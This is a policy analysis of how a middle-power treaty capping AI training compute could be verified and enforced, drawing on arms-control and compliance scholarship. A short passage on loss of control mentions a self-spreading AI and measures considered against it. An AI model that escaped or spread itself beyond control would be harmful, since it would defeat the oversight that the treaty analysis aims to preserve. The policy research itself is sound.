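These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit. If they recognise it only half the time, 40 visits give a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one of five cheating sites and a 10 per cent chance of catching a lone one. A government that wanted to cheat would probably use a single site, so the figures for a lone site matter more. If the evidence of a breach lasts, the odds improve with time. Over three years of independent draws, inspectors would have a 49 per cent chance of visiting the lone site at least once.

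The MIRI draft avoids the problem by requiring continuous checks at every declared site, which would be a much bigger operation. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and at that rate, 200 data centres would need 400 inspectors. A reasonable compromise would be to station people or sensors at the few largest sites, which can exceed the cap in hours or days, and inspect a sample of the rest.

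Neither 68 nor 20 per cent covers undeclared sites, since a random draw cannot pick a site that is not on the list.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

A hidden data centre still needs electricity, and its chips turn nearly all of it into heat. Both are easier to notice at larger sites. The descriptions below come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the times are based on the same $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second per chip.

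| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | A very large site, usually with its own substation |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container |

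Satellite images work well for the first two rows. In a test, one program that searches them for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single piece of public research and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed MIRI's cap in a month without standing out in satellite images.

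Electricity records also have limits as a way to find data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and a site of that size uses no more power than many ordinary businesses. An operator can also keep its use out of utility records by generating its own electricity.

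Deliberate hiding makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult.

A member government can order power companies, chip sellers and builders to hand over their records at home, but not abroad. Scher and colleagues rely on this power in proposing that governments find all clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, those above 100 within a hundred days, and the smallest within two years. This timetable looks optimistic for the smaller sites, and it works only if the government searches in earnest. If the government itself owns the hidden site, other members have to rely on intelligence, surprise visits and whistleblowers.

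### People who know

A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check such restrictions and ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and paying whistleblowers as the American financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

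A whistleblower can reveal things that satellites would miss, but an accusation proves little until inspectors confirm it. A careful government can also make leaks less likely by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them as little as possible. The national channels promised in the Paris Declaration would not be enough, because an engineer's own government might be running the project she wants to report. She would also need a way to reach the joint office directly.

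Inspectors can also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. People can lie, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to establish whether they have. Scher proposes that companies regularly have at least five employees from different departments sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would not stop a determined conspiracy, but each additional signatory is someone who might refuse to sign.

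### Data centres with American owners

American companies own many of the largest sites in member countries, but the United States would be outside the agreement. The MIRI draft makes each country responsible for any organisation within its jurisdiction, whoever owns it, and lets owners keep their chips. Norway could adopt the same rule and require an American company to register its Norwegian chips and admit inspectors as a condition of operating there.

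Getting useful records could be harder. A data centre may be in Norway while the logs, the code and the engineers who understand them are in Seattle. The company may also be renting the machines to a customer whose work it cannot see, and the US government might forbid the company to hand over certain information.

Members could start with less revealing information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer, a new method that they rate as moderately effective. Inspectors would learn that a customer had rented 1,000 chips for a month, enough to reach the cap, but not what the customer did with them. They could then ask the customer for an explanation. A customer could avoid notice by splitting its order between several companies, so cloud providers would also have to verify their customers' identities.

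Training runs split across borders are a bigger gap. Suppose an American developer trains one model with $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations in Norway and the same number in Texas. The total is 40 per cent over the cap, but the Norwegian records show a run below it. Members would have to count the whole run wherever it took place, make the developer declare the part done abroad, and watch for heavy data traffic between the sites. They still could not check what happened in Texas. If the developer trained the model entirely in Texas and only ran it in Norway, a training cap would not apply in Norway.

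### Judging outsiders from a distance

Members also need to know what American and Chinese developers are doing in laboratories they cannot enter. Trade records show roughly how many chips a country has received, and satellite images show where the large data centres are. Neither shows whether a site is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Outsiders can learn more from published models. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. DeepSeek published both numbers for its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives $6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than three times MIRI's cap. Leading American developers usually keep these numbers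 secret, so outsiders guess from the model's performance and the developer's known data centres. They learn nothing this way about a model that the developer keeps for itself, which could be the most important kind if it is automating AI research.

There would rarely be doubt about whether an outsider had exceeded the cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. The middle-power plan bases its penalties on how dangerous an outsider's research has become, which would be harder to judge. Leaks, incident reports and tests of released models might justify restricting imports of a particular model, but they would be a poor basis for a total embargo and a much worse one for using force.

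### Whether a cap on computation would keep working

The main objection is that the amount of computation may soon be a very poor measure of danger. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. Barnett, like Scher, works at MIRI, but he acknowledges how fragile a halt would be.

Better methods are the most predictable threat to a cap on computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If $10^{24}$ FLOP were the right cap today, members would have to lower it to $10^{22}$ after a little over four years if methods improved threefold a year, or after about 14 months if they improved sixtyfold. At the slower rate, a breach that needs 1,000 chips for 29 days today would need only 12 chips for the same time after four years,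 fewer than the 16 that anyone may keep without declaring them. Because the estimates vary so widely, negotiators cannot know how long their cap will remain low enough.

Developers are also learning to train a single model on chips in many places. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips would match the 1,000-chip site in the example and cost roughly $30 million, and none would have to be declared. The MIRI draft forbids combining small clusters, but enforcing the ban would require detecting violations. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet companies to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. Skilled cheats might disguise that traffic, and he considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse.

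Some models give better answers when they run for longer, but the MIRI cap does not count the computing used to run a model because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model became dangerous when it ran for long enough, members would have to monitor its use on every machine that could hold it. Very heavy use would still need large data centres, which inspectors could already be monitoring.

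Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. For an AI that could spread by itself, he cites a RAND report that considered measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, though even those might fail. He considers other problems reversible, such as governments refusing to accept inspections.

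He also thinks there may be no clear warning before it is too late, so he advises governments to act early. They could track chips now, sell fewer to small buyers and offer those buyers remote access instead. These steps would cost middle powers fairly little and be useful even without a cap.

Lowering the cap is the simplest response to better methods, but it makes inspection harder, because each reduction brings in smaller sites that are harder to find. Limits on research would slow the improvement in methods, but they are much harder to check than limits on large training runs. Scher reports that developers worked out about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Inspectors could not find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers would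 eventually need more chips to test them, and inspectors might notice those larger experiments.

Research limits have a further weakness in an agreement among middle powers, because most frontier research happens in the United States and China. A ban covering only members' researchers would barely slow that research, and anyone in a member country could use the published results. The cap would lose its value almost as fast as it would without the ban. The objection is weaker against MIRI's own plan, in which the two leading countries would also restrict research.

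Members could test what models can do to track how quickly the computation needed for a given ability was falling. Each year they could test models trained just below the cap, and lower the cap if those models had abilities that once required much more computation. An unexplained jump in ability could also reveal forbidden research. Testing cannot replace the cap, because it happens after a model has been built and may miss a dangerous ability. But members' existing institutes could run the tests, and they could start with openly available models before members had agreed on any inspections.

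## What keeps members compliant and what happens after a breach

In the inspection procedure sketched earlier, every member receives the inspectors' finding. How members should respond to a breach depends on why states break treaties, which scholars have disagreed about since the early 1990s.

### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. A treaty takes years to negotiate and many ministries have a say in it, so the result usually suits the states that sign. Officials then follow it much as they follow other rules. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove this tendency with statistics, and adopt it as a working assumption. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change an economy.

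Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the rest were developing countries that did not know how to collect the data. On this view, members should clarify the rules, help those that struggle to follow them and make everyone's conduct visible. They can then press a state that still breaks the rules until it has no excuse left.

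Chayes and Chayes's best example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States stayed in the treaty, complained for years and tied later arms agreements to the dispute. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes conclude that treaties can survive a good deal of cheating, just as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it by ten miles an hour.

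In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that states mostly comply, but think this is because most treaties require so little. A school orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier pieces. They measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 was meant to limit American and Soviet nuclear forces, but it allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

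Deeper agreements, which require members to change their behaviour more, are harder to enforce. In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut them by 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats can expect to be punished for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts get larger. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a cap that stops frontier training is clearly a deeper commitment than a promise to share test results.

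Some cheating is also deliberate. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan built the cruiser *Atago* 20 per cent larger than it had announced, and neither vague treaty wording nor a shortage of engineers could explain the difference. The United States missed most Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were hard to check and compliance was poor. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new ships, and almost every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both easy monitoring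 and the threat of detention. Its AI equivalent would be a requirement to keep chips at registered sites, backed by the power to switch them off.

A training cap would require much more change from some members than from others. Kenya could comply with a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP without changing anything, while France would have to stop Mistral from training its largest models. Compliance by 19 of 20 members would still be a poor result if the twentieth were France.

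### Whether treaties change what states do

Even a state that makes real sacrifices after signing a treaty might have made them anyway. The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday transactions. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that countries that had made the promise were less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that had not. She concluded that the legal commitment itself restrained them.

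Jana von Stein disagreed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII once they were ready to comply with it, so those that signed already differed from those that did not. When she accounted for this selection, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand, and still found an effect. But matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, which excludes a government's private intention to keep its word.

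In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern across many treaties. They searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

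Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child performed worst and was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

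The team compared treaties outside trade and finance with and without complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning that an authority can impose a specific penalty, was associated with better results. This supports Downs and colleagues and is discouraging for an AI agreement with inspections but no penalties.

Two problems weaken this evidence. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that meant to comply all along, which is von Stein's objection again. The comparison also combines human-rights treaties with security treaties. Governments rarely have reason to act on a report about a foreign prison, but they do when a report reveals a rival's secret reactor, so oversight may work better for security treaties than the average suggests. However, the team had already announced comparisons by enforcement and by number of parties in its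 published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not simply pick out whatever pattern turned up.

Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, especially those with fewer than about five. Downs and colleagues offer a possible reason: a few states with little need to cheat can agree on stricter rules and enforce them. An AI agreement with 20 members would be small by UN standards but still much larger than a five-country treaty.

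### How soon members must catch a cheat

A penalty deters only if it comes soon enough. The standard model for working out how soon is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which, as the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes, has dominated research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

Suppose each member gets $R$ in every period while all comply. A member that cheats gets more, $T$, until the others find out after $L$ periods. The agreement then collapses and each state gets $P$, which is less than $R$, from then on. States care less about the future than the present, so a payoff in the next period counts for only $\delta$ times as much as one now, a payoff two periods away for $\delta^2$, and so on. The two choices are worth:

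$$\text{Comply: } \frac{R}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{Cheat: } \frac{T(1-\delta^L) + \delta^L P}{1-\delta}$$

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$\delta^L \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.5 and complying is worth 30.

| Periods until detection | $\delta^L$ | What cheating is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 |
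| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 36.1 |

The members have six periods to catch the cheat. If governments were more patient, with $\delta = 0.99$, they would have 68. But $\delta$ also falls if governments doubt that the agreement will last, so an agreement that looks fragile gives its members more reason to cheat.

Inspectors who visit a random sample of sites cannot guarantee that they will detect cheating by a certain date. If they detect it with probability $q$ each year, the average value of $\delta^L$ is $q\delta/(1-(1-q)\delta)$. With the payoffs above, cheating stops being worthwhile once $q$ is above about 11 per cent. Forty random visits a year to 200 sites would therefore be enough, because they have a 20 per cent chance of reaching a lone cheating site. If inspectors recognised only half the breaches they saw, $q$ would be 10 per cent, which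 is just too low.

Compliance is harder to maintain in agreements without the leading AI powers. If outsiders keep racing, the members' restraint makes the world only slightly safer, so $R$ is not much better than $P$. If $R$ falls from 3 to 2, the members must catch a cheat within two periods instead of six.

The calculation fails if cheating can bring a decisive gain. Once $T$ is above 21 in this example, even detection after one period is too late. It also depends on the others still being able to punish the cheat when they find out. If a state could secretly build a superintelligence that nobody could resist, it would not have to fear punishment later, so inspectors would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

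Middle powers are less exposed to this problem than the United States and China. A Canadian company that secretly trained a model with ten times the permitted computation would probably still be behind the American leaders. It would gain money and prestige, but not control of the world. Later penalties could take away much of what it gained.

### Who decides that a member has cheated

Ending the agreement is a crude punishment for a breach, because if 19 members resumed dangerous training after the twentieth cheated, they would make themselves less safe. A penalty aimed only at the cheater is better, but someone has to impose it.

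Under the general law of treaties, the other parties can suspend a treaty with a state that has seriously breached it, but normally only if they all agree. A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without that agreement. In a treaty with 20 members, one ally of the accused state could therefore block joint suspension. If the treaty instead required agreement from two-thirds of the other 19, it would take seven allies to block it.

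Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members approved retaliation only once. Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has approved rulings and requests to retaliate unless every member objected, including the one that won the dispute. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the time without this change.

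But governments can still avoid penalties that are almost automatic. The countries that use the euro agreed to limit their budget deficits, with fines for those that kept exceeding the limit. In 2003, France and Germany were over it, and the finance ministers declined to take the next step against them. After the debt crisis, the European Union (EU) changed the rule so that a fine would pass unless a weighted majority of ministers opposed it. When Spain and Portugal came up for fines in 2016, the European Commission proposed setting both at zero. By 2025, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

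Downs and colleagues argue plausibly that leaders keep penalties low enough to bear because they know they may want to break the rules themselves when a powerful industry demands it. An AI agreement among France, Germany and Canada, which all have AI companies to protect, could easily end up with similarly lenient penalties.

The EU fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had misreported its finances. Misreporting is easier to prove than bad policy and harder to excuse, so members of an AI agreement might do best to reserve automatic penalties for hiding chips, deleting records or refusing inspectors. Disputes over whether a company truly miscounted a training run could go to a panel of experts from uninvolved countries.

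Penalties can also start small and rise. An operator that goes 5 per cent over the cap through a counting error could get three months to correct its records, and perhaps some help. A government that hides a data centre should immediately lose access to the members' shared computing and markets. If every offender started with the smallest penalty, a cheat could accept it as a minor loss. Downs and colleagues stress that a penalty works only if the cheat loses more from it than it gained by cheating, whether or not that loss matches the harm done.

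### Letting others do the punishing

Punishing a member that cheats helps all the others, but only those that impose the penalty lose anything by it. Suppose one of 20 members cheats and will stop only if at least 15 of the other 19 impose sanctions. Each of the 19 would gain 1 if it stopped, but those imposing sanctions would each lose 0.4. If 15 act, they each end up 0.6 better off, while the four that do nothing gain 1. Every government would like to be one of the four, but if five hold back, the sanctions fail.

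The costs would also be very unequal. If the Netherlands broke the agreement, for instance, a ban on buying from it would hurt South Korean chipmakers far more than Kenyan shops. The UN Charter addresses the same problem in sanctions only by giving the states that suffer most a right to consult the Security Council.

The treaty could make failure to punish a breach, as the middle-power plan suggests for members that give in to a superpower. But somebody would then have to punish the state that failed to punish, which raises the same problem. A promise written into national law might be more reliable. If each member's parliament had already voted that a confirmed breach would suspend the offender's trading privileges, a reluctant minister would have to persuade parliament to stop the suspension rather than just put off a decision.

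It also helps if a punishment does little harm to the states that impose it, or even benefits them. Visa bans, which Scher and colleagues list as a means of pressure, do those states very little harm. Excluding a member that cheats from a shared data centre, unlike an export ban, benefits the other members because it leaves them more computing power.

### The ozone treaty's committee

The Montreal Protocol has one of the most successful procedures for dealing with breaches. Any party can report another, the secretariat can raise a problem, and a party that expects to miss a target can report itself. A committee of ten parties, two from each region of the world, looks into the case and tries to agree on a plan. All the parties then decide whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty. Suspension could expose the state to the trade bans on outsiders.

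Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it said it could not stop making CFCs by the deadline at the end of the year. Its economy had collapsed, so it fitted the Chayes account well. The other parties supported international aid, but they also demanded regular data and restricted Russian CFC exports, over Russia's objections. With foreign money to close or convert its factories, Russia stopped production in 2000, about five years late.

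A country that reports itself to such a committee can expect help, so it has less reason to hide its difficulties. In an AI agreement, this approach would suit a poorer member that lacks the staff to inspect its data centres. It would do little about a rich government that wanted to exceed the cap, since it would not need help and would have no reason to report itself.

The ozone treaty has also faced cheating by companies. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again by 2019. Scientists took about six years to notice the problem, even though the gas, unlike an AI training run, can be measured in the air by anyone with the right instruments.

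### The return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained the boldest attempt so far to make penalties automatic. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain or France alone could therefore bring the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it.

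Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal. When the United States tried to bring back the UN sanctions in 2020, almost every other member of the Council rejected the attempt because the country was no longer taking part in the deal. Britain, France and Germany did not file a complaint until 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September (GMT).

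The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, but only after six years in which nobody used it successfully. Russia and China then declared the return of sanctions invalid and said they would not enforce them. An automatic rule can settle what the law is without making a government stop a ship or freeze a bank account. The sanctions' effect on Iran is hard to tell because the country was already under heavy American sanctions, and Israel and the United States had bombed it that June.

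An AI agreement could copy the voting rule without the long delay. Members could let the joint inspection office, as well as governments, start the process, and have it start automatically if a confirmed breach continued for 60 days. This would take some pressure off individual governments, but it would also make it harder to hold back a penalty while talks were going well.

### Deposits

Each member could also deposit money when it joined, get it back with interest if it complied, and lose it if it cheated. In *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2009), the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt show how this can make cooperation worthwhile even if nobody can force a state to contribute later. If some states refuse to pay the deposit, the others get their money back and the scheme doesn't start, so no state is left cooperating alone.

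Requiring each member to pay a deposit avoids much of the free riding in punishment, where each state leaves it to others to act. Members don't need to organise an embargo, because the state in breach has already paid, and they would gain by sharing its deposit. However, they might then find a breach because they want the money. It would be safer to spend forfeited deposits on inspections or on help for poorer members.

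The deposit has to be large. If a government expected a forbidden model to bring in $100 million and had a 20 per cent chance of being caught, cheating would remain attractive until the deposit reached $500 million ($0.2 \times 500 = 100$). Better inspections could reduce the deposit needed. Deposits should depend on a country's computing power rather than the size of its economy, because a country with few chips has little opportunity to cheat.

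No deposit could outweigh the value of a decisive military advantage. A deposit could deter breaches that offer smaller gains, but only if someone holds the money where the depositor cannot reach it. Western governments showed that this is possible when they blocked roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, but they may also have made some governments more reluctant to leave money abroad.

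The euro's budget rules originally included deposits too. A country that kept running an excessive deficit was supposed to deposit up to 0.5 per cent of its GDP, which would become a fine if the deficit was still excessive after two years. But the deposit was due only after the other governments voted to require it, and they never did. Members of an AI agreement should therefore pay their deposits before it takes effect, while they are still keen to join and none has been accused of a breach.

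### Leaving lawfully

A member that expects a penalty may prefer to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice if the state itself judges that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state must explain its reasons.

North Korea used this right to withdraw after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection, in February 1993, of two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. North Korea gave notice the next month, then suspended it after talks with the United States, with one day left in the notice period. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving and that only the one remaining day of notice applied. Other governments have never agreed on whether this was lawful. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a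 nuclear weapon.

Threatening to leave can also be useful. *Bargaining Short of the Bomb* (Kwong, 2025) describes how Iran could use such threats to seek relief from sanctions, first by talking of withdrawal, then by giving formal notice and finally by offering to come back. Giving notice could get other governments to negotiate, but leaving might weaken Iran's position, because they would then doubt its promises and might prefer harsher measures. Iranian officials had threatened to leave if the UN sanctions returned, but Iran was still a party at the end of 2025, three months after the sanctions came back.

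Founders could reduce these problems when they draft the treaty. The notice period should restart each time a state announces its withdrawal, which would have closed the loophole North Korea used. Inspectors should also stay until the last day of that period. Finke's four months is based on how long it takes to build a frontier data centre, but a departing member may already have one. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap within seven hours after the inspectors leave.

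A treaty can also keep a state responsible, after it leaves, for what it did as a member. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed there before that date. In March 2025, the Philippine authorities arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague. The continuing duty mattered only because a later government, led by a successor who had fallen out with the Duterte family, chose to honour it. An AI agreement could similarly require a departing member to let inspectors finish any open investigation, and hold its deposit until they finish.

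Members could also demand back the benefits they had provided, though nothing could recover what the recipient's engineers had already learned. In 2009, the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to reclaim it if the buyer left its inspection agreement. AI chips supplied through a shared programme could come with the same condition. A departing country might refuse to return them, so it would be safer to keep the chips in other members' territory and give the country access over the internet, which those members could cut off.

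These clauses make leaving less attractive, but they also make governments more cautious about joining. Kwong argues in the Iranian case that the aim should be to make staying worthwhile rather than to remove the right to leave. Founders should also be wary of a clause that ends the whole agreement if membership falls below the entry threshold. In a group made up of the rich democracies and India, India's departure would leave the remaining members far below the middle-power plan's population threshold. Under such a clause, any Indian government could threaten to end the agreement just by giving notice of withdrawal.

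## What became of treaties made without the largest powers

Governments have several times made agreements that one or more of the largest powers refused to join. Some changed what their members did, and a few changed what outsiders did. A middle-power AI agreement would depend mainly on influencing outsiders, because its members control so little of the world's AI compute.

Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so researchers look for indirect signs. If conduct changed before the treaty existed, something else probably caused the change. If a government made a sacrifice it had no other reason to make, the treaty probably mattered. Researchers also compare members with similar outsiders, but this doesn't solve the selection problem that von Stein raised about the IMF's rules.

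### What members gave up under the landmine ban

The Ottawa treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Canada led the negotiations outside the usual disarmament talks, where a single government can block a text. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

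Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 members of the Mine Ban Treaty, of which 94 have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once made these mines. By 2025 only 12 still made them or kept the option open, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Of the roughly 40 that had stopped, 36 were members. A government that just thought mines were out of date could have left its stocks in storage, so the treaty probably affected what members did, even without penalties. But Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks and still has some.

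Casualties are a poorer measure of the treaty's success. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about twice as many as in 2013, the year with the fewest casualties on record. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. The total also includes people harmed by explosives that governments did not lay. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 and improvised mines caused 2,077. Armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states, lay most of the improvised mines.

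### What outsiders did

According to Amnesty International USA, whose figures run to 2020, the United States has used only one antipersonnel mine since 1991, stopped exporting them in 1992 and stopped making them in 1997. Most of this restraint began before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, but the public campaign against mines may have helped.

The United States has also changed its landmine policy repeatedly. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, counts seven policies since 1996. Barack Obama's administration limited the use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump's administration lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden's restored it in 2022 but sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. The Pentagon dropped the limit again in December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine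 Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that American forces may also have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, but the evidence concerns antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. China is not known to be making mines now, but it remains on the campaign's list of producers. It votes for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. Such votes are weak evidence of restraint, because Myanmar has also voted for the resolution since 2022 while laying more mines.

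The estimated stockpiles of countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty have fallen from about 160 million mines in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. But much of that drop came from a lower figure that China gave in 2014, and nobody outside China can confirm how many mines it destroyed.

The political scientist Adam Bower is more positive about the treaty's influence. According to E-International Relations' review of his book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he found that several states outside the treaty partly adopted its ban and accepted a complete ban as a distant goal. Others promoted narrower rules that would let them keep mines, which suggests that they felt some need to respond to the treaty. Bower also considered what would have happened with great-power support and concluded, according to the review, that going ahead without it had done no harm on balance. This is plausible, since the United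 States had wanted an exception for Korea, and other governments would have wanted their own. But Bower wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when mines were less useful to most governments than they are now.

### Leaving when the threat grew

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty because of the threat from Russia. Finland followed in April. All five gave the required six months' notice, and the last exit took effect in February 2026. Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the number all members have destroyed. Finland plans to start making a million in 2028.

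Military need does not fully explain these exits. In 2024 the armed forces of Latvia and Estonia both concluded that they did not need to leave. Latvia's commander said that other weapons were more effective and that guarding minefields would take too many soldiers. The governments may have wanted to reassure voters or warn Russia, or they may have changed their minds. Finland later helped launch the Call for Control, so a government can favour international limits in one field while abandoning them in another.

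The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a state withdraw during a war, so Ukraine could not leave lawfully. In July 2025 it instead declared the treaty suspended, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The treaty does not permit suspension either, and campaigners for the ban reply that the drafters meant the treaty to apply in wartime. Ukraine is still a party, but according to Human Rights Watch it has since made and used antipersonnel mines, which the treaty prohibits.

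The treaty also offers little help when one member accuses another. In July 2025 Thailand said Cambodia had laid new mines along their border, and Cambodia denied it. Thailand asked for clarification through the UN Secretary-General on 24 July. The two countries fought until 28 July, and Cambodia did not reply to the request until October.

### Two ways to ban nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its 75 members to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined and that all nine boycotted the first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

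No member had nuclear weapons when it joined. South Africa and Kazakhstan once had them, but got rid of them in the 1990s. Nearly all members had also already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any, so the new treaty changed little even for its members. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the total to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

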